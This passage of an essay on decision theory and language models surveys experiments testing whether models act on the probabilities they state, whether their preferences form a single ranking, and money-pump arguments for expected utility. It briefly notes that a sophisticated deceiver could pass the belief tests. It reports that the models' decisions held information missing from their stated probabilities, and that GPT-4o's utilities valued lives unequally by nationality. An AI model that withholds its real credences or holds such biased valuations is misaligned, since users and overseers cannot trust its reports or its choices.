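The first test is whether the decision adds information about the true state once the stated probability is known. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only a third of them. If 50% of that third have the disease and only 20% of the rest do, the model's decisions contain information about the disease that its stated probabilities leave out. This can't happen with a perturbed utility maximiser that reports its real credence, because the same credence always produces the same action probabilities.

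An agent that states random probabilities and takes random actions would pass this test, so the second test checks whether the agent's choices change with its stated probabilities. With two actions, the agent must not become less likely to diagnose the disease as the probability it states for the disease rises. With more actions, the condition is called cyclic monotonicity. When there are only two possible states, each action is scored by its value when the disease is present minus its value when the disease is absent. The average score, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, must never fall as the stated probability rises.

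Suppose the numbers are 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for "defer" and 1 for "ill". If a model chooses these actions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time when it states a low probability, the average is 0.25. If the shares are 40%, 30% and 30% at the next level of stated probability, the average rises to 0.45. The researchers don't know the model's utilities, so they search for the numbers that make the smallest increase between levels as large as possible. If the average still falls between any two successive levels, the model fails the test.

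Yamin and colleagues proved that no such test can establish more than these two conditions without assumptions about utility. If both are met, the same data could have come from a perturbed utility maximiser whose real beliefs are the stated probabilities (with C convex, but not necessarily strictly convex). This doesn't show that the model holds those beliefs, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass the test.

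### Four medical tasks

The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. For each task, they used 200 cases and repeated each five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

Every model failed the first test on every task. To measure how badly, the researchers trained one program to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the model's decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the mean squared error.

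| Model | Average over four tasks | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair for the averages, but less so for heart disease, where even the best model's decisions contained a noticeable amount of information that its probabilities did not. For colic, however, knowing DeepSeek-R1's decisions made the predictions slightly worse.

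The models did better on the second test. In 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In 6, the data were compatible with no movement between some levels. In the remaining one, Llama on the fever task, choices clearly moved the wrong way at some point, but only by a small amount.

Some of the failures in the first test may come from noise. When the researchers repeated the same request for a probability, the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. If a stated probability and a decision are both noisy readings of the same belief, together they are more informative than the stated probability alone, so the decision can improve the prediction even if the model is not withholding anything.

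Separate contexts add to this problem when a model reasons before answering. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write five pieces of reasoning about a case, then sampled several probabilities after each. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model that states a probability in one context and decides in another may therefore have reached a different view in each. Asking for both in one reply avoids this, but lets the model adjust its decision to fit the probability it has just stated.

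The researchers in the medical experiment also tested coherence among probabilities, a separate criterion, by checking whether each model's overall probability for a disease matched the weighted average of its probabilities for subgroups of patients. The models were usually much less consistent than an ordinary statistical predictor, and those that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on this one.

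### Exaggerated probabilities and stated payoffs

An agent can pass both tests while exaggerating its probabilities, which is an important fault. Suppose an agent acts on credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 but reports them as 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. The reports distinguish the same cases as the credences and put them in the same order, so the agent passes. An observer who doesn't know the agent's utilities can't tell whether it exaggerates its probabilities or needs a higher probability before it acts.

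Stating the payoffs removes that freedom. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave models decisions with two kinds of mistake. If acting wrongly costs F and failing to act when one should costs M, acting is best when the probability is at least

F / (F + M)

In the invoice example, F is 58 and M is 2, so the threshold is 58/60. The team tested six small models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on cases from 20 datasets about subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same reply.

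When the prompt mentioned payoffs, the probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 more than sampling noise would explain, although the evidence had not changed. This shift violates Savage's axioms and is a different fault from choosing the wrong action.

Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions for three of the larger models. The models were then trained on their own earlier probabilities, each averaged over five answers, and the actions that followed from them. After training with written reasoning, the same three models made fewer than 2% of their decisions against their stated probabilities when the payoffs were worded in a familiar way. The trained models did less well when the payoffs were described in unfamiliar ways, and three of them did worse than they had with only a reasoning prompt. Because the targets never included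 the true outcomes, the training taught the models to act on their probabilities but did not make those probabilities more accurate.

Larger models seem to need less help acting on the probabilities they state. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models cases about kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for probabilities, bets, and decisions with stated thresholds or costs. For each case, they inferred one number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, which should work if the model acts on a single belief.

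The most capable models came close to acting on the probabilities they stated. Predictions of their choices ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, and a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. GPT-5.6 Terra switched actions at thresholds close to those the prompts implied. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was worded as a bet. Their choices still varied with the inferred probability, so they may have something like degrees of belief that they translate badly into probabilities.

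### Contracts for coding tasks

One of the most useful beliefs an agent can have is whether it can do a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it could decline any contract. Before deciding, it stated its chance of success. It then saw the result of each contract it accepted and its total profit.

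The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. Each contract was equally likely to use either kind. They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later. A model that accepted or declined every contract would therefore make nothing on average, while one that could perfectly predict its success would accept half the contracts and make an average of $0.50 per offer. They ran 512 series per model.

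Every model was overconfident. Its average stated chance of success was above 50% on the first contract and remained so on the ninth, after it had seen its own failures. Most models did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't, but usually improved at this only slightly with experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or how often it accepted contracts, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only somewhat less overconfident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose.

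A model can raise its profits by being more selective, even if its estimates stay too high. Suppose it states a 90% chance of success for half its tasks but succeeds on 70% of them, and states 70% for the rest but succeeds on 30%. If it accepts every contract with a stated chance above 50%, it accepts them all and breaks even on average. If it accepts only those above 80%, it makes an average of $0.40 per accepted contract, or $0.20 per offer.

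Barkan and colleagues found that the decisions were nevertheless approximately rational given the stated estimates. For each level of accumulated profit w, they found the threshold t that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and nearly all decisions fell on the right side. At the threshold, a rational agent is indifferent, so

t·u(w + 1) + (1 − t)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 then fixes the rest of the utility function. For example, if the threshold at w = 0 is 0.7, u(−1) is about −2.33, so losing a dollar matters more than twice as much as gaining one. All the utility functions increased with profit and implied that the models were risk-averse.

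This evidence for rationality is weaker than it seems. Utilities calculated this way must increase with profit whenever the thresholds lie between 0 and 1, so that result was guaranteed. The thresholds were also fitted to the decisions, and a very low threshold will predict nearly all the decisions of a model that accepts almost every contract, even if the model ignores its estimates. The models gave the estimate and the decision in the same line, which makes it easier for the two to agree than in the medical tests. The prompt may also explain some of the risk aversion, because it included an instruction to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about.

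Barkan and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet 3.5's sharp drop in acceptance to risk aversion, but the prompt also told it to maximise profit, for which the right threshold is 50%. If that was its goal, it was acting on lower probabilities than it stated. We can't tell from its decisions which explanation is correct, for the same reason that the medical tests can't detect exaggeration.

The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for the contracts so that a model could not solve the task before estimating its chances. In a separate experiment with longer software tasks, they allowed some models to reason, and those models predicted their success no better than the others. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so newer models may be more or less overconfident.

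### Bad beliefs and unstated knowledge

If Barkan and colleagues are right, the contract models acted on their beliefs, but those beliefs were inaccurate. An agent that thinks it has a 90% chance of success should usually accept the contract, and doing so is consistent with expected utility theory even if the agent loses the dollar. The medical models had a different problem, since their decisions reflected information missing from their stated probabilities. Their decisions may also be consistent with the theory, because they could be maximising expected utility with credences they did not report.

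The distinction matters for correcting an agent. If an agent succeeds on half the tasks to which it gives a 90% chance, a developer can treat its 90% as 50% and make better decisions with the same estimates. But this correction can't add information that the estimates lack. Yamin and colleagues adjusted the medical models' stated probabilities to match how often the diseases occurred, and in every case the models' decisions still contained information that the adjusted probabilities didn't. A hospital that saw only those probabilities would miss some of the information the model had extracted from the patient's record.

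## Preferences that fit a single ranking

An agent can act on every probability it states and still have preferences that no utility function fits. Suppose the invoice agent prefers paying an invoice to querying it, querying it to rejecting it, and rejecting it to paying it. Paying would then need a higher utility than itself. Researchers disagree about how often language models have preferences like this, partly because they offered models different kinds of choices and counted failures differently.

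### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

The best-known evidence for coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a devastating asteroid impact. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes.

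They then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their statistical model, an outcome x has an average utility μ(x), but its utility varies from one comparison to the next with a standard deviation of σ(x). The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both standard deviations are 1, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that were left out of the fitting, the answers probably reflect a single ranking.

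More capable models had more coherent preferences on several measures. In the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if the choices were made by coin flip. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and the value these models placed on a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

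The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the questions were translated, contained typos, had relabelled options or followed long software logs. A stable ranking can still be objectionable. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The method gives similar results on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, across seven models and four subjects, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

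### Order effects and averaging

These rankings depend partly on how researchers treat order effects. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference in the only way a forced choice permits. They therefore averaged the answers over both orders, so that always answering "A" counts as a 50% preference for each option. The utilities then fitted much better.

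The better fit is weak evidence of indifference, because averaging would also cancel an ordinary bias towards the first option. GPT-4o might instead have been unable to compare the money with the car. If it was indifferent at $3,000, an extra $100 should have made it prefer the money. If it kept answering "A" across a wide range of amounts, indifference could not explain that. Whether a rational agent must be able to compare any two options is a separate dispute.

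In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, which made 12 sets of comparisons per model. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable choice in every pair. Random choices would fit a single ranking in only about one set in 400. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

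Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether a single ranking existed, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, it moved a violation from worst of the seven to second least bad. But averaging over severity and order gave four of the five models a single ranking, and those four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

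Averaging can therefore create a ranking that a model never follows in any one setting. The problem is probably smaller for Mazeika and colleagues, who averaged only over presentations of the same two outcomes.

Averaging a model's choices can also produce a cycle, even if each choice follows a consistent ranking. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Condorcet described this paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

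Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a mixture of latent rankings often predicts a language model's choices better than a single ranking does. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between jokes, between people to sacrifice in a self-driving car dilemma, between cities by population, and between isotopes by half-life. Even with the wording and order fixed, the choices were more intransitive than a single ranking with random noise would produce. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

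Their noise test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, so it does not directly refute the model of Mazeika and colleagues, which gives each outcome its own standard deviation. However, no choice of standard deviations could produce GPT-OSS's cycle. The extra rankings also probably do not always represent different values. The best fit for OLMo 3 7B used nearly five rankings of cities by population, even though only one order is correct, so some of the rankings may just be different ways of guessing. Fitting Gemma 4 31B took one ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes.

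### Strengthening one feature at a time

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making outcomes gradually better. If an agent prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A improves.

The researchers built 100 "ladders" from outcomes in the *Utility Engineering* list. Each ladder has seven versions of one outcome that differ in only one valued feature, ordered from least to most desirable. For instance, a ladder could run from a very deep recession to a very mild one. The researchers compared every version with the same 30 statements, running 20 trials per pair, half in each order. For each ladder and statement, they plotted the seven win rates, which gave 3,000 curves per model. A curve passed if it never fell from one version to the next.

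| Model | Curves that never fall, thinking mode off | Thinking mode on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The 16 configurations averaged 59.5%. Thinking mode helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. This roughly agrees with what Tak and colleagues found for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

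Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and GPT-5.5 judged them, so the tested models might simply have disagreed with the order of the steps. People reviewed the ladders and sent 35 back for revision. The final 100 were those that passed three checks, one of which required GPT-5.5 to put the seven shuffled steps in exactly the intended order. The strongest evidence against such disagreement is that when the tested models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the intended one 97.3% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 without thinking did so 99% of the time. Most failures therefore conflict with the model's own direct comparisons.

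### What a dip in the curve means

The pass rate understates how consistent the models are at each step. A curve fails if it drops by even one trial out of 20 at any of its six steps. If the steps were independent, an average pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps went the right way. For GPT-5.4 Nano, thinking mode would have raised that figure from about 80% to 91%.

A dip also need not be a cycle, because it contradicts a single ranking of average utilities only if it crosses 50%. A model that chooses one step over a statement 90% of the time and the next step 80% of the time still prefers both steps to the statement. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows the better outcome to have a lower win rate if its utility is more variable. For example, an average advantage of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a win rate of 84%, while an advantage of 1.2 with a standard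 deviation of 2 gives 73%.

Ajayi and colleagues included less strict measures for this reason. On average, the best-fitting curve that never reverses direction accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates. A statistical test found a significant trend across the steps in 77.2% of cases. They also predicted left-out choices from the step number and the comparison statement. The predictions ranked a chosen option above a rejected one 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% with the steps shuffled. The models clearly respond to the improvements, even though their choices often don't follow the full order.

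The test is too lenient in one respect, because flat curves pass. A model that ignored the ladder and always chose the comparison statement would score 100%. Flat curves are often reasonable, since the comparison statement can be preferable to a very bad outcome however much that outcome improves. But Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, also had the flattest average curves and the fewest significant trends. Thinking mode reduced the share of significant trends in all six models in the table, so some of its benefit may come from flatter curves.

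### Whether coherence grows with scale

The ladder test showed no clear trend with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 with thinking mode on or off. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, passed 60% of curves without thinking, slightly more than GPT-5.4 passed with thinking on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, might make the small model's preferences more coherent.

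The conflict with Mazeika and colleagues may be partly due to the range of model sizes tested. Their 23 models included some with about half a billion to two billion parameters, which may have had trouble understanding the questions. Coherence could rise steeply as models become able to make sensible comparisons, then level off. The newer replication fits this explanation, since fitted utilities predicted 93.6% of the choices left out of the fitting for Qwen3.5-9B and 93.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

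But levelling off does not explain why GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version. The two tests probably measure different abilities, and size seems to help more with ranking outcomes that are far apart than with keeping seven similar outcomes in order. The ladder test included no current frontier models, so the trend may also have changed.

### Representation theorems as tests

The tests Andrews recommends need only a model's answers to invented problems, so a researcher doesn't have to decide which answers are correct. But the classical representation theorems concern every possible comparison, and some axioms, such as continuity, place no restriction on a finite set of choices. Andrews therefore uses revealed preference theory, which economists developed for finite records of purchases.

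Suppose a purchasing agent has $10 a day for paper and toner.

- On Monday, paper costs $2 a pack and toner $1 a bottle. The agent buys 4 packs and 2 bottles for $10, although 2 packs and 4 bottles would have cost $8.
- On Tuesday, paper costs $1 and toner $2. The agent buys 2 packs and 4 bottles for $10, although Monday's purchase would have cost $8.

On each day, the agent could have spent less by buying what it bought on the other day. If more of both goods is better, no utility function fits these choices.

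The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such patterns. A bundle x is revealed preferred to a bundle y if the agent chose x when it could have afforded y, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. GARP requires that, if x is revealed preferred to y, the agent never chooses y at prices where x costs less than y. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they maximise some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the quantity of each good.

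The critical cost-efficiency index measures how close purchases come to satisfying GARP. It is the largest fraction e for which the violations disappear when the budgets used in the comparisons are multiplied by e. The purchasing agent's index is 0.8, because neither alternative costs strictly less than the budget once the budgets shrink to $8. An index of 1 normally means that there is no violation. But if both bundles had cost exactly the same on Monday, any reduction in the budget would remove Monday's comparison, and the index would be 1 even though GARP still failed. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random avoids this problem, because exact ties then have probability zero.

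In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues applied this index to GPT-3.5, using budgets for risky assets, payments over time, gifts to others and food. According to Andrews, the average score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in comparable experiments. The result, now mainly of historical interest, showed early on that a model could allocate budgets consistently. However, the tasks had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so GPT-3.5 had fewer chances to fail than it would have had in more varied tasks.

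### Testing beliefs and preferences together

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito devised a stricter test than GARP, one that checks whether an agent's beliefs are consistent as well as its preferences. The agent spends a budget on tickets that each pay $1 in one possible state of the world. Its purchases pass the test exactly when they maximise expected utility for some single set of credences and some single concave utility function over money. Concavity means that the agent is not risk-seeking.

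Suppose the invoice agent can buy tickets that pay $1 if an invoice is genuine and tickets that pay $1 if it is forged. The agent makes two purchases and has the same evidence about the invoice each time.

- With $100 to spend, "genuine" tickets cost 80 cents and "forged" tickets 20 cents. It buys 110 "genuine" and 60 "forged".
- With $200 to spend, "genuine" tickets cost 60 cents and "forged" tickets 40 cents. It buys 180 "genuine" and 230 "forged".

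These purchases satisfy GARP, because the agent could not have afforded the second bundle the first time. But an agent that isn't risk-seeking would buy more of a ticket that costs four times as much as the other only if it thought that ticket was at least four times as likely to pay out. The first purchase therefore implies a credence of at least 80% that the invoice is genuine. By the same reasoning, the second implies a credence of at most 60%, so no single credence fits both purchases.

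The test thus detects conflicting beliefs without asking the agent for probabilities, so it avoids the question of whether stated probabilities are beliefs. It is also demanding, since an agent counts as irrational if it prefers known odds to unknown ones, or if money is worth more to it in some states than in others. Andrews describes weaker versions that permit these preferences. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had run such a test on a language model.

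### Choosing between portfolios

Simple financial choices have produced some of the most favourable results. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models, with thinking mode off, choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return of 2% to 18% and a standard deviation, the measure of risk, of 10% to 55%.

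All 12 models chose the portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever there was one. They also passed a continuity test, in which the researchers gradually changed one portfolio from worse to better than a fixed alternative and checked whether the preference switched. In the transitivity test, Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent in 85.7% of the relevant sets of three, and the other models in 95.7% to 100%. In these tests, the researchers averaged over both orders of the options to correct for the effect of position.

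Without that correction, position had a strong effect. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the models nearly always chose the same letter. Any agent should be indifferent between identical portfolios, so this supports Mazeika and colleagues' view that models break ties by position. Breaking this kind of tie by position also does the user no harm.

The weakest results were for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. Here it requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a clearly worse third one is added. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122 out of 1, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Expected utility theory requires only that the worse option not reverse the preference, and Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference was fairly stable even when its strength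 changed.

They did not test the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. They assumed a form of expected utility in which a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percentage points, has the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means greater aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, but by different amounts. The estimates were 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini. Given a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 35%, these values predict that GPT-4o will choose the safer one and GPT-4o mini the riskier one. Both models can be coherent, but a user who leaves the decision to one of them gets that model's attitude to risk.

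Training could also change this attitude. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained towards a β of 0.0045, its choices on new menus gave an estimate of 0.00456. The training also nearly eliminated its preference for one letter over the other when the portfolios were identical.

### Why the type of choice matters

Portfolios are easy to rank because only their risk and return matter, and a single trade-off between the two settles every choice. Moral violations and political outcomes have no common scale. The ladder results also varied by subject. Without thinking mode, the average pass rate was 68% for ladders about life and species but 38% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because there were only four ladders about life and species and three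 about personal freedom.

Whether cycles appear also depends on how far apart the options are in value. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid impacts are often far apart, so even a rough ranking avoids cycles. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together by design, so small shifts in a model's judgement can change their order.

Studies also differ in how strict their tests are. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles among sets of three outcomes, while Wasson and colleagues required one ranking to fit all 21 comparisons among seven violations. Seven items form 35 sets of three. If each set had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 70% of seven-item groups would have no cycles. A cycle rate of 1% and a pass rate of 60% are therefore less different than they appear.

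## The argument that avoiding exploitation requires expected utility

Current models often violate the expected-utility axioms, but a well-known argument predicts that more capable agents won't. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007 and 2008, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent violates any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose something it values.
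2. Highly capable agents will not fall for such trades, because giving things up for nothing is a form of incompetence.
3. By the representation theorem, highly capable agents will therefore behave as if they maximised expected utility.

Philosophers have mostly used the first premise to argue that rationality requires the axioms, which is a claim about how agents ought to choose. Omohundro and Yudkowsky instead predict which agents people will end up building. The two claims need different support, because an irrational agent can still exist, and an agent can avoid losing money in ways that no theory of rationality demands.

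### Three contracts and a corrupt dean

Gustafsson illustrates the money pump with a new professor in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but she prefers C to A because C pays so much more. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

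A professor who knew the whole sequence in advance would stop early. She would see that moving to B leads to paying for A, and since she prefers C to A, she would stay at C. Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that also works on people who look ahead. The dean makes up to three offers:

- Pay $20, keep A, and hear no more offers.
- If she refuses, swap A for B.
- If she refuses again, swap A for C.

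She reasons backwards from the last offer, which she would accept because she prefers C to A. When the dean offers B, she is therefore really choosing between B and C, and she would take B. This means that at the start she is really choosing between B and A less $20, and she prefers A less $20. So she pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

This reasoning relies on decision-tree separability, Gustafsson's name for the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has already passed up. The dispute over completeness is largely about this principle.

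### Pumps for transitivity and independence

Transitivity also excludes some preferences that don't form a cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. He is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but he prefers three lumps to one. Gustafsson turns such preferences into a cycle by adding small costs. The drinker prefers three lumps for 2 cents to one lump free, one lump free to two lumps for 1 cent, and two lumps for 1 cent to three lumps for 2 cents. Because these preferences form a cycle, the dean's scheme works on him too.

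The method fails if a cent is too little to break the tie. For example, someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still have no preference when the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson answers that this kind of indifference works like an inability to compare the trips, so his money pump for completeness also applies to it. This part of the argument for transitivity therefore depends on the argument for completeness.

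The example for independence uses the earlier agent that scores a gamble by its average payoff minus a fifth of its standard deviation. The agent holds a ticket that depends on two coin flips. If the first coin lands heads, the ticket pays $20. If it lands tails, a second flip determines whether the ticket pays $20 or nothing. A trader offers to leave if the agent pays 10 cents. If the agent refuses and the first coin lands tails, the trader will offer $8.50 in place of the second flip.

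The agent knows that it would take the $8.50 over the flip, as before. If it refuses to pay the 10 cents, it therefore has a 50% chance of $20 and a 50% chance of $8.50, which scores about 13.10. If it pays, it has the original ticket less 10 cents, which scores about 13.17. So it pays, although it could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers.

Gustafsson has another money pump for the best-known apparent counterexample to independence, which comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in that both options in the first include an additional 89% chance of $1 million. Independence implies that this shared chance shouldn't affect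 which option people prefer.

This pump needs fairly weak assumptions. Gustafsson's argument for the full independence axiom needs more, including completeness and transitivity.

### The missing pump for continuity

Suppose an agent prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. This agent violates continuity. If it had two bars and a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, it would pay a cent to remove the risk, even if the risk were a thousand times smaller.

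Gustafsson considers this almost as bad as a money pump, because a trader can collect a fixed sum in return for taking on as small a risk as the trader likes. But the agent's loss is not certain, since the cent might save its life. He concedes that a ban on such payments may be less compelling than a ban on sure losses. He also describes a way of ranking gambles that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. No trader can inflict a sure loss on an agent that ranks gambles this way.

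The argument's first premise is therefore false as stated. This is a limited problem, because without continuity one can still have a theory much like expected utility, in which some goods take absolute priority over others. Losing completeness would be a bigger problem, because an agent that can't compare some options has no utility function that represents its preferences, and Gustafsson's arguments for the full versions of the other axioms assume completeness.

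### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent with no preference between two options might be indifferent between them, or it might have a preferential gap, meaning that it ranks neither option at least as high as the other. A small improvement to one option, called a sweetening, can distinguish the two cases because it always breaks indifference but may not close a gap. If GPT-4o was indifferent between $3,000 and a car, for example, an extra $100 should have given it a preference. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) describes someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a poet. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and she has no precise way to trade off pay against fulfillment. An extra dollar of salary wouldn't settle her choice, so she has a gap.

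The sweetening test can suggest a gap in her preferences where there is none. Suppose she is indifferent between law and poetry, and also between poetry and law with an extra dollar, but prefers law with the dollar to law without it. Her preferences are then complete but not transitive, and her choices look the same as if she had a gap. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, concludes that the test shows a gap only to someone who already has a reason to favour transitivity over completeness. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which tests of this type reveal incompleteness. They suggest that the results may be a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete. The difference hardly matters for predicting what capable agents will be like, because neither incomplete nor intransitive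 preferences fit a utility function.

### A policy that blocks the pump

Let A be the job as a lawyer, A− the same job with $1 less in pay, and B the job as a poet. An agent has A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. If the agent accepts, the trader then offers to swap B for A−. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them, so neither swap goes against its preferences. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

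However, the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps. It might stop at B, having only exchanged one job for another. It can rule out a loss by adopting a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down A, it will refuse A− and keep B. The agent loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

Even in a longer series of trades, the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it reasons backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. It prefers X to Y, but X is worse than A, so the policy requires it to take Y. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A, so everything the agent could get by turning down A was worse than A. An agent that reasoned backwards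 would have foreseen this and kept A, so it would never have faced this choice.

An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming can still lose money, but so can an expected-utility maximiser. Such a loss shows a lack of information rather than a fault in the agent's preferences.

### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson agrees that the two-swap pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, and he offers a longer one that is meant to force a loss. The agent starts with A, and the trader makes up to four offers:

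- Pay $1 and keep A.
- If the agent refuses, pay $2 and keep A.
- If it refuses again, swap A for B.
- If it refuses a third time, swap A for B−, a slightly worse version of B.

At the last offer, the agent has a gap between A and B−, so it might take either. It should therefore accept B when the trader offers it, because refusing could lead to B− but not to anything it prefers to B. At the $2 offer, it has another gap, between B and A less $2, so it might pay. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $2 but could not lead to anything it prefers to A less $1. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep a job it already had.

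The pump relies on a principle of precaution, under which an agent should not enter a situation where it might choose something worse than what it gives up and can't get anything better. But an agent that follows the policy does not face this risk. By the last offer it has turned down B, so it will refuse B− and keep A. It can safely refuse every offer, and paying $1 is worse than keeping A for free.

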